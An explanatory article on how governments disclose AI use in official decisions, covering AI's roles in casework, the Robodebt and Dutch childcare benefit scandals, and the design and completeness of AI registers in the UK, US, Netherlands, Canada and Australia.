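# Disclosure of AI involvement in official government decisions

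## What does it mean to disclose AI involvement in a government decision?

Disclosure of AI involvement means telling people that an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part in an official decision. AI involvement can be as minor as an official using AI to find a document or summarize a file. It also includes using AI to rate applicants, write letters and, at some agencies, decide cases that no official looks at. Governments differ over which of these uses officials must disclose, to whom, and when.

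Automated decisions are older than AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, includes traditional rules-based systems, such as one that calculates a rate of payment from a formula. People write every step of such a system, so anyone who has the rules can redo the calculation by hand. For most of the AI now entering government offices, developers instead train a model on past cases or large amounts of text. The model learns its own way to get from input to output, which even its developers often cannot restate as a list of rules. An agency can therefore fully explain a formula by publishing its rules, but it has no such rules to publish for a trained model. A person who receives a refusal letter usually cannot tell which kind of system was involved.

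### Five roles for AI

An invented claim shows the range. Marta cleans offices, her hours change from week to week, and she applies for a housing benefit that depends on her income. Her file holds sixty pages of payslips, bank statements and letters. AI can enter the handling of her claim in five roles, which run roughly from the least influence to the most:

- Searching. The caseworker asks an AI search tool for the rule on irregular earnings. The tool returns three passages from the benefits manual, and the caseworker reads those and nothing else.
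- Summarising evidence. A language model, a system that produces text, reduces the sixty pages to one, and the caseworker works from that page.
- Scoring or recommending. A model that learned from past claims puts the chance that Marta has understated her income at 80% and recommends refusal.
- Drafting. The caseworker decides to refuse, and a language model writes the letter, including the paragraph of reasons.
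- Deciding. A system checks the claim, refuses it and sends the letter. No official opens the file.

The order is only rough. If the summary omits that one payslip covers five weeks rather than four, Marta may lose her benefit even if the caseworker is careful afterwards. A draft letter that the caseworker completely rewrites may have no effect on the decision. Drafting still ranks high because any appeal Marta makes will be against the stated reasons, and a language model can supply plausible reasons that the caseworker never had.

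A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. A caseworker who gets ninety seconds per file and sees only the score has the authority but not the information or time. Even reviewers with enough time are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An agency can therefore sincerely describe a system as advisory even when its staff accept the advice every time.

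### Decisions, rules and policy documents

Marta's refusal is a decision about one person. It is addressed to her, she can usually appeal it, and many legal systems require the agency to explain it. The regulation that fixes how caseworkers count irregular earnings is a general rule that binds everyone in Marta's position. If officials used AI to sort the public's comments on the regulation or to draft its clauses, they would affect all of those people at once without writing to any of them. The regulation may in turn be based on a policy document, such as a ministry paper that proposes tighter income checks to save money. The paper binds nobody, but ministers act on it, and the law seldom requires its writers to explain how they wrote it.

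AI can play most of the same roles in all three, but some mistakes affect more people than others. An error in Marta's file harms Marta, while a false statistic in the ministry paper can pass into the regulation and from there into thousands of files whose caseworkers used no AI.

### Channels of disclosure

Governments can tell people about AI involvement through at least six channels. They differ in who reads them, when, and what the reader can do next.

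| Channel | Main readers | When | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry: one item in a public list of the AI or algorithmic systems a government uses (an "inventory" in the United States) | Journalists, researchers, auditors, legislators | At any time after publication | Learn that a system exists, compare agencies, ask for more |
| Individual notice: a message that AI was or will be part of a person's own case | That person | Before the decision or with it | Correct the data, ask for human review, decide whether to appeal |
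| Stated reasons: the agency's explanation of the outcome | The person and any adviser, then an appeal body or court | With the decision | Test whether the grounds are true and lawful |
| Published record of a rule: the proposal, the evidence and the agency's replies to comments | Companies, campaign groups, citizens, later judges | During consultation and in any lawsuit | Attack the evidence before the rule takes effect, or ask a court to set the rule aside |
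| Label on a document: a line stating that AI helped to produce it | Anyone who opens the document | On reading | Judge how much checking the text needs |
| Release on request under freedom-of-information law | The requester, often a journalist or lawyer | Weeks or months after asking | Obtain contracts, test results and internal guidance that the agency did not volunteer |

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, divides transparency instruments into proactive ones, where the government publishes information without being asked, and reactive ones, where it responds to a demand. Registers are proactive, while replies to information requests and disclosures ordered by a judge are reactive. The report also mentions a tool that governments could adapt for disclosure, an automatic message sent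 when someone takes part in a particular process, which would be a form of individual notice.

Reactive channels work only when somebody already suspects something. Marta cannot request the test results of a scoring model she has never heard of. A register entry would give her, or more likely her adviser, a name to put in the request. But the entry would not show that the model had scored her own claim. For that she needs a notice or a statement of reasons.

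### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

Advocates claim five benefits for disclosure. One is that people can contest decisions. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 135 countries, argues that without public disclosure people may not know when a government is using AI, how it affects decisions about their lives, or how to challenge a harmful outcome. Marta would get this benefit only if the notice reached her before the appeal deadline and someone had the power to reverse the refusal.

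Outside scrutiny can reveal problems that a single case doesn't show. Suppose the scoring model rates everyone with irregular hours as suspect. A researcher with ten thousand outcomes can see the pattern, but Marta sees only one refusal, which might be correct. Disclosure may also make the agency more disciplined, even if nobody outside reads it, because officials have to find out what a system does, what data it uses and which law it operates under before they can write it down.

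Disclosure also supports democratic control, because legislators and voters cannot approve or reject a use of AI they do not know about. This argument is strongest for general rules and policy documents, where no single person has a decision to appeal. Finally, many governments hope that openness will earn public trust. This is the easiest of the five claims to doubt, since a person who learns that AI helped to decide a case may well trust the decision less.

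A disclosure that serves one of these purposes can fail the others. A technical register entry may be excellent for the researcher but unreadable for Marta. A one-line label on her letter would give the researcher nothing to analyse.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred under-reporting and invited the person to disprove it. If the person could not, it demanded the money back. This method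 is unreliable for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lived on benefits and truthfully reported no income for thirteen fortnights. Averaging assigns that person A$1,000 in each of the thirteen, which looks like concealed pay. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that the department's own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication.

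Few of the people who needed to know about the averaging were told clearly. The 2015 proposal to a Cabinet committee left it out and promised "no change to how income is assessed", although the Department of Social Services had advised that the plan needed new legislation. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that many complainants did not realise the system would average their income if they failed to enter a figure for every fortnight. The number of reviews was then rising from about 20,000 a year to an estimated 783,000. Glenn also judged the debts accurate on the information the department held, a conclusion that is no longer accepted. A royal commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, later concluded that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office. The National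 Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues in another department during work on the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated.

Robodebt did not use AI, so a duty to disclose only AI would not have covered it. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to use AI but settled on fixed business rules after the national science agency's data unit said the data might not be good enough. Even so, Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that it took Senate hearings, court proceedings, a class action and the royal commission to establish the details, and that this would be harder still for a system that cannot show how it reached its decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt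 Scheme (2023) therefore addressed automation in general, recommending that departments explain automated decision-making on their websites in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

Disclosing the method may not have been enough. Critics were publicly attacking the averaging by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years, with changes and a pause. Officials were still hiding the weakness of its legal basis. The government gave up the practice only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke social security law. It then cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected.

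### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority ran applications for childcare benefit through a risk classification model, which picked out claims that might be incorrect or fraudulent. The human rights organisation Amnesty International found that the model's inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities, and the affair brought down the government. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a question-and-answer sheet in Dutch, describes the model as a self-learning algorithm and as a small but important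 part of the scandal. In terms of Marta's claim, the model had the scoring role, which is easy to leave out of a statement of reasons. A letter can explain in full why an agency thinks a parent's paperwork is wrong without mentioning why it examined that parent.

### How common is a duty to disclose?

Disclosure duties are still rare. Adams and colleagues report that 24 of the 135 countries they assessed (18%) require disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest rate among their seventeen measures of AI policy. But 58% have some framework on the transparency of AI in general. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments are not holding their own systems to the standard they set for AI elsewhere.

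The share of countries with an enforceable duty is probably below 18%, because the count includes any adopted framework, which can be a statute, a policy, a strategy or a non-binding guideline. The data also stop at 30 September 2025, the day Colombia issued a binding directive that requires public bodies to publish the purpose and developer of each algorithmic system and the data it uses.

Disclosure frameworks are very unevenly distributed. Canada and the United States both have one, as do 36% of the countries in South and Central America, 31% in Europe, 20% in Asia and Oceania and 10% in the Middle East. The study found none in the 39 African and eight Caribbean countries it examined. It also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries, eleven more than have a disclosure framework, were using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or the rule of law. Mass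 biometric surveillance accounted for more than half of the cases.

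## What do public registers of government AI contain?

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first governments to open public registers of algorithms, in September 2020. Each city began with a handful of entries on systems such as automated parking checks in Amsterdam and chatbots in Helsinki. Das and Guha (2026) report in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* that similar lists followed in Nantes, Antibes and Lyon, and then in national governments. They also cite a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area, but only three had a mandatory list of uses. Another ten had a list to which agencies could contribute voluntarily.

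### From system to entry

A register depends on officials noticing that they use a relevant system, which can be hard when the AI is one feature of software they bought for something else. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) consists of a template and a public repository of completed records. According to the government's 2023 guide for public bodies, also titled *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each central department names one contact, who finds the tools in scope. For each tool, a lead official gathers answers from the staff who use it, the data scientists who built it and any outside supplier. Lawyers, data ethics staff, press officers and senior managers may all have to clear the text. The lead then sends the record to a central team, which uploads it to GOV.UK, the government's website. After gathering the information, most teams need three to five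 hours to write a record.

The guide recommends completing a record even when a public body can't publish any of it, because doing so makes staff think through a tool's risks and who is accountable for it.

A tool needs a public record from its pilot onward. The team changes the record's phase to "Retired" when it stops using the tool. The record stays online, so people whose cases went through the tool can still find it.

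### Two tiers

Tier 1 of the template is for the general public and contains the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a team email address. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It covers who owns the tool, why the body introduced it, how it fits into the decision, what models and data it uses, and what risks the body has found. It gives the owner's job title but not their name. *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022), an earlier version of the field list, defined the "senior responsible owner" field the same way.

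The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's revised *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) separates questions about models from questions about datasets. This is useful because a department may buy a model whose training data it has never seen and then run it on its own files.

### Which tools and bodies the UK covers

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) currently requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or deals directly with the public. Significant influence includes meaningfully assisting or supplementing a decision, so a tool is still in scope when a person signs off on the final decision.

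A model that scored Marta's housing claim would clearly qualify. A dedicated tool that summarised her sixty pages probably would too, because the government's examples include a tool that summarises text from the public for officials who then decide. It is less clear whether a caseworker pasting the same pages into a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot would count. The government exempts ad hoc use of Copilot to transcribe and summarise internal meetings, but gives no example of a caseworker using it on a claim. A department's single contact may also find this use the hardest to spot.

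The rules leave out models that support broad policy, such as one that forecasts demand for a service. They cover a tool that summarises responses to a public consultation, even if the summary feeds into legislation. A department would therefore have to register AI that summarised the public's comments on the regulation behind Marta's refusal, but generally not AI that drafted the ministry paper on which the regulation was based.

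The term "algorithmic tool" covers statistical models and "complex algorithms" as well as AI. It is debatable whether it covers a scheme like Robodebt, whose averaging was simple arithmetic but had severe effects. The 2023 guide suggests that it does, since the guide treats a tool's use as typically more relevant than its complexity.

The mandate binds government departments and the arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) that serve the public or routinely deal with it. Councils and police forces may publish voluntarily. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records*, the repository's search page, lists 37 organisations, including some councils and some police forces. Local councils run Housing Benefit in Britain, so the mandate would not cover a council's scoring model for a claim like Marta's.

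The ATRS is therefore much narrower than a list of all government AI. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records a parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether the government had a register of AI systems. A minister, Ian Murray, answered by describing the ATRS. His description was accurate, but a department's internal tools and policy models can all be missing from the ATRS.

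### Exemptions

A public body that wants to withhold information has to imagine that it has written a full record and received a Freedom of Information Act request for it. It publishes what it would release, and removes or makes less specific what it would redact. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. The UK government expects such cases to be rare. It prefers a vague answer to an empty field, and recommends that a body explain any field it leaves out, for example with "EXEMPT: National security".

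The publishing body makes these judgements itself. It can ask the central team for advice, but the policy does not provide for outside review. Commercial secrecy is the exemption most open to overuse, because many tools involve a supplier. The government says that suppliers who want to sell tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this much openness, and it tells public bodies to say so when they invite bids.

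The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, has cited the register's exemptions policy in a freedom-of-information dispute. According to a decision by the ICO, the regulator that handles such complaints, DWP argued that departments need not publish in the register what information law would exempt. That argument can't determine what a requester is entitled to, because the register's rule itself depends on information law.

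### From voluntary to mandatory

The government published the standard in November 2021 and at first let public bodies choose whether to use it. On 6 February 2024 it announced that all departments would have to, and that December it published the detailed scope. Public bodies had published very few records while the standard was voluntary. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at 125, and Das and Guha collected 133 in the summer of 2026.

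Departments also met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. The target excluded their arm's-length bodies and any tools they had missed by March, so meeting it is weaker evidence that the records are complete than it may seem.

The mandate is government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so a later government could change it without a vote. It contains no penalty for a department that publishes late or not at all. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the central team, has already been disbanded, as Saran (2026) reported in July in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. In March of that year, the Government Digital Service evaluated the records' effect on public trust, according to its *Working in the open*.

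### A published record

DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* is a record for a fairly modest tool. Its first field gives the tool's name. The second, the description, explains that Employment and Support Allowance is a benefit for people whose disability or health condition limits how much they can work. Claimants enter their medical conditions on an online form, which a DWP agent uses to help decide whether they are eligible. The tool helps the agent by comparing each condition entered with a central list and finding the closest match, as GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports. For example, a claimant might type "bad back" when the list has only the names of particular spinal conditions.

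The first fields in Tier 2 list the organisation, the team, the senior responsible owner's job title and the role of any supplier, so a reader knows where to send a question or complaint. The next fields cover how the tool fits into the decision and what staff do with its output. In this case the agent still has checks to make. The Independent quotes one, on the code that refers to the health condition and medical evidence.

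The template also includes a question about appeals. A DWP spokesperson told The Independent that a caseworker always makes the award decision and that anyone who disagrees can appeal. However, that appeal is against the benefit decision, and a claimant who doesn't know about a wrong match would have no reason to mention it.

The technical fields cover the model, its data and its performance. The reported figure is 87% correct predictions, so roughly one match in eight is wrong before an agent checks it. The percentage does not show how often agents catch the errors, or whether the tool does worse on rare illnesses than on common ones, and a claimant with a rare illness would need to know both. The template ends with risks and impact assessments.

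Of the roles AI could play in Marta's claim, this one is closest to summarising, because the tool turns a person's own words into a standard entry that the caseworker then uses. GB News's headline said the tool would "make decisions on who is eligible" for benefit payments, even though DWP had described an agent making the decision.

### Four other designs

The United States lists uses of AI rather than tools, so one model that an agency uses for three jobs can take up three entries. An executive order started the inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The current rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Agencies must take an inventory at least once a year and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies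 may withhold sensitive uses.

M-25-21 classes a use of AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Every public entry gives basic facts such as the purpose and stage of development. For a high-impact use, the agency must also answer questions about testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and appeals, all of which M-25-21 requires for such uses. The memo presumes that decisions about federal benefits are high-impact, so an agency using a federal version of Marta's scoring model would probably have to answer these questions. But each agency decides whether its own uses are high-impact, and if it decides that one is not, it doesn't have to answer the most revealing questions.

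The Dutch Algorithm Register covers both AI and other algorithms used by ministries and municipalities. The OECD's policy database lists the register as non-binding (*Algorithm & AI Register*, 2025), but it is large. Das and Guha collected 1,507 Dutch records, about eleven times the UK total, although the UK mandate excludes local government. About 91% of the Dutch records described systems in operation. The Dutch form also has a field for the legal basis, which few registers include. Such a field might have helped with Australia's Robodebt scheme by requiring officials to record which law permitted the income averaging, though they could still have recorded the wrong one.

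Canada's federal government opened its AI Register in November 2025 with about 400 systems. For this first version, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal administration, drew on material that institutions had already released, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. In Das and Guha's data, 44% of the Canadian entries were for systems in development, so readers can learn of some systems before they affect anyone. According to the same data, the register has no field for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation.

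Australia requires a statement from each agency instead of an entry for each system. On 31 March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency, or DTA (2026), gathered the statements in one central register. All 94 agencies under the obligation had published one, and another 20 had done so voluntarily. A statement must cover eight elements:

- the agency's intentions in using AI
- the type of use, by the DTA's categories
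- any use that the public deals with directly
- monitoring and protection measures
- compliance with the government's AI policy
- compliance with legislation
- the date of the last update
- a public contact

An agency's statement can cover all eight elements without listing its AI systems. *Australian Digital Health Agency*, a page on APS AI Tracker, a website that uses a language model to read the statements and follow changes, finds all eight in that agency's statement. It classes the agency's uses of AI under headings that include compliance and fraud detection, but finds only one tool named, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A researcher could not tell from the statement whether the agency has a fraud model.

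Statements can still record a large change. Until October 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, stated that it did not use AI for any of its functions. Its new statement discloses that it uses AI in service delivery, public advice and case management, including for summarising, as APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows. The office also commits not to use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. The statement's "last updated" field contains a row of Xs instead of a date.

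| Scheme | Unit of entry | Legal force | Scope | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ATRS | One tool | Government policy, mandatory for central government, with no statutory penalty | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | Publish from the pilot stage; mark as "Retired" when use ends |
| US: federal inventory | One use | Statute, with details in M-25-21 | AI uses in federal agencies, except defence, intelligence and sensitive uses | At least once a year |
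| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | One algorithm or AI system | Non-binding | National and local public bodies | Each body maintains its own entries |
| Canada: AI Register | One AI system | Government commitment, no statute | Federal institutions, including systems in development | The Treasury Board Secretariat revises the central list |
| Australia: transparency statements | One agency | Government policy, mandatory for 94 agencies | The agency's overall use of AI | At least once a year, and after a significant change |

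### Common and rare fields

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They report 17 registers and similar lists, but their 120 pairwise comparisons correspond to 16 (14 national lists and two databases that span many countries). They mapped every form to the same 23 fields and noted which ones each list included.

All the lists gave the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Fifteen gave the type of technology, and fourteen had a description and the stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a system were much rarer. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals. The Netherlands and the United States had a field for risks, France and the Netherlands had one for legal basis, and France and the United States had one for outside evaluation.

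The UK result looks wrong on two of these points, since the ATRS template has fields for both appeals and risks. Das and Guha may have used the repository's search categories, such as organisation, function and phase, instead of the full records. Their broader finding would hold even with the UK result corrected, because most of the lists would still have no field for either appeals or risks.

Agencies do not always fill in every field in a register. The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9% of them. Argentina's form had five fields, all of them filled in. Some of the US blanks are probably intentional, because agencies answer certain questions only for high-impact uses. Even so, a person looking for the appeal route in a particular entry will often find nothing.

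The forms also show little sign of becoming more alike. Das and Guha measured similarity as the number of fields two forms share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.53, and lists that began within two years of each other were not significantly more similar than the rest. These differences make it difficult to compare governments by counting entries. An Australian statement can cover a whole agency, while the US inventory supplied 3,611 of the records. The space agency NASA contributed the largest share of the US total, 14.6%, but it decides few cases like Marta's.

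Two lists for the same country can also describe largely different systems. Das and Guha matched entries in national registers with those in Public Sector Tech Watch, a database that covers European countries. For the UK, they could confirm only six matches between 133 entries from the national repository and 135 from the database. Differences in naming and in what counts as one system may have hidden other matches, and the two lists have different rules about what to include. Still, neither can be used as a complete count of the AI systems that the British government uses.

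## How complete and accurate are the registers?

The US federal inventory held 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. A longer list can still omit systems, and its entries can still be empty or wrong. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers recorded for individual uses of AI across the three releases. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over, because each release replaces the one before it.

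Their results and audits from other countries point to four kinds of failure. In terms of the model that scored Marta's housing claim, they are:

- Missing system. The agency uses the model, but the register has no entry for it.
- Blank field. There is an entry, but the answer about appeals is empty or a stock phrase.
- Reclassification. The agency moves the model into a category with fewer questions, so it no longer has to say anything about appeals.
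- Stale entry. The entry describes an earlier version of the model, or lists it as active after the agency has retired it.

Readers can see when a field in the register is blank. They can usually detect a reclassification only by comparing the entry with an older copy, and a missing system only if they have heard of it from another source.

### Following one use through three releases

Das and colleagues first had to work out which entries described the same use of AI. None of their matches came from identifiers. The 2024 file had no identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 files had them in different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries lacked them.

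The study compared entries only within the same agency. It first paired identical titles, and long titles when one began with the full text of the other. Software then scored every remaining pair for similarity, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the office name at 8%. An algorithm picked the set of one-to-one matches with the highest total score, and the first author checked each match above a threshold. For example, he accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between a climate change assessment tool and an asset assessment tool.

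This gave 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, 170 of them from the manual check. Only 150 uses could be traced through all three releases. As a test, the 2023 release was also matched directly with 2025. The direct match agreed with the route through 2024 for 143 of the 150 uses and contradicted it for one. The other six had no direct match.

The matches therefore look reliable, but 801 entries from 2024 had no match. Some of those uses had probably ended. Agencies may have renamed, merged or split others, so the study can't show how many uses left the inventory without explanation.

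### Reclassification

In 2024, agencies had to label each use of AI "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting", both or neither. For 2025, the White House merged the first two labels into one, "high-impact", defined by the same kinds of effect. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, they labelled 228 high-impact in 2025. They classed the other 44, about one in six, as something else, and no longer had to answer questions about impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for them.

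Sixteen of the 44 uses went into a category called "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. The other 28 moved further, to "not high-impact", which requires none, and for 18 of them the agency gave no reason.

The written justifications were often poor too. Das and colleagues found 109 of them in the whole 2025 inventory, but only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which essentially restated the definition, for all 32 of its entries in this category. One of those entries was LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department had described identically in both years. The department's offices also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

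Some of the 44 changes may be correct. An agency could have been too cautious in 2024, or could have stopped relying on a tool's output. Agencies also moved 13 matched uses in the other direction, from neither category into high-impact. But when an agency gives no reason, readers can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or trying to avoid questions.

### Blank fields

Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025 than in 2024. For example, the share left blank on how they had developed or bought a system fell from about one in five to under 3%. However, most of the change in each direction came from a single agency. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years, including what data a system uses and whether this includes personal information. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers, and the Department of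 Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

Justice left the question about personal information blank in every 2024 entry that required an answer, but left none blank in 2025. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all its entries in 2024, then left it blank for all 159 in 2025. For one of these, the Care Assessment Needs Score, the department's 2024 entry listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In 2025 the department left the data questions blank, though nothing indicates that the system had changed. A drop in the total number of blanks can therefore reflect how one department filled in its forms, and is a poor measure of how well the public can understand any particular system.

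Some answers are also nearly as uninformative as blanks. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the person in charge had relied on the department's AI governance practices. The Interior Department changed most of its answers on whether systems had security approval from yes to no, including for 52 matched uses. It may have reinterpreted the question, since an approval can apply to a larger system that contains the AI, but it did not explain the change in the entries.

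The gaps are largest in the information that an affected person would most need. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 44.9% of deployed high-impact uses, and reported established training for operators in only 18.1%. Human involvement is hard to call meaningful if the reviewer has had no training in when to doubt the output. The 2025 form also dropped questions on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, how the agency told people about its use and whether they could opt out, so this missing information is not counted as blank answers.

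In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it reviewed. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) examines the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) more closely. The auditors interviewed staff, read documents, and tested the agency's internal inventory from June 2025, which supplies data for the public one. They found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of AI uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development.

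GAO also objected to an IRS inventory entry that combined three uses of one model. The IRS had built the model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose whom to audit for suspected non-compliance. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks to taxpayers could differ. The IRS disagreed, saying the three uses had a similar goal. Even if the IRS is right, the public can't see the risks of each use separately.

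Staff cuts were part of the cause. The IRS began reviewing every entry for quality in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after cuts to the team. In May 2025 the team was accepting entries that contained only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none.

In September 2026 another watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, looked at the records behind the entries. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector examined five uses and found testing documents for one. Staff said they had checked the data in other cases, so the missing documents do not prove that nobody did the tests. Five cases are also too few to give a rate for the whole agency. But an outsider who asked for testing documents for the other four entries would have received none. The IRS agreed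 to standardise its checks and promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026.

The form for Canada's register has few questions about the people who work with AI. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries and coded what each contained about the technology, the organisation around it and the judgement of staff. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, but entries rarely explained how those employees learned to interpret an output or recognise an error. Many did not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification and summarising, where errors are normal.

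The Canadian border agency uses a system called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the Canadian register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a reader can't tell whether they treat it as a hint or as an instruction to search someone. Researchers describe such gaps as "bureaucratic silences". That description is partly an interpretation, since an official who fills in every field on the form has not hidden anything. But a completed Canadian entry may still lack the information needed to judge whether human involvement is meaningful.

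Germany's main federal platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, with no explanation, for every system that Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato analysed in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The researchers turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists and applied them to two existing platforms, rating each item as met, partly met, unmet or impossible to check from outside.

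### Missing systems

GAO could look for missing systems at the IRS because it had access to the people who used them. The inventory omitted the AI, including biometric identification, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told GAO that they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. The inventory also lacked several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information to build cases. The investigators' unit blamed unclear instructions about commercial tools and planned to add seven uses. GAO warned that more uses could be missing because the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents.

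Even if an agency recorded every use of AI internally, its public inventory would be shorter. Of the 126 active uses on the IRS's internal list, 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. The rules allow these omissions, so the public list covered less than half of the agency's active AI uses.

Registers can also give little detail about common commercial AI tools. For 2025 the White House moved these tools into a separate file, where each agency states once whether it uses commercial AI for a given task. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in this file, and that 86.7% reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports. The file doesn't record what data staff enter or how they check the result. If a federal caseworker used Copilot to summarise a claim like Marta's, the only public record might be the agency's general statement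 that it uses commercial AI for that task.

In Canada, only 42 of more than 200 federal institutions appear in the register. Some of the others may not use AI, and this was only the first version, so their absence does not show that they are hiding systems. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses in processing visa, study permit and work permit applications, may also be missing. Das and colleagues could not find it by name, even though lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. It may be listed under a different name, but an applicant who had read about Chinook would then have difficulty looking it up.

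Police and welfare systems are often missing from European registers. Peljto and colleagues found no entries from Germany's federal criminal police or federal police on either platform. They cite reports of AI in law enforcement, but their example concerns one German state's police, so it is weak evidence that the federal forces use AI. They also summarise earlier work showing that the first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. In a 2024 study, Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

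In the UK, the Home Office used AI tools on asylum cases without entering them in the national register. The small overlap between that register and the European database may be a sign of other gaps.

Australia has two audits of what agencies publish. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises a study led by University of Sydney researchers for a research centre on automated decision-making. In February 2026 they reported that few agencies linked to their AI statement clearly and directly, as the government recommends. They also found no statement for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency considers those 30 out of scope, so the dispute is over which bodies must publish a statement. The researchers recommended putting the statements in one place, which the agency did the following month.

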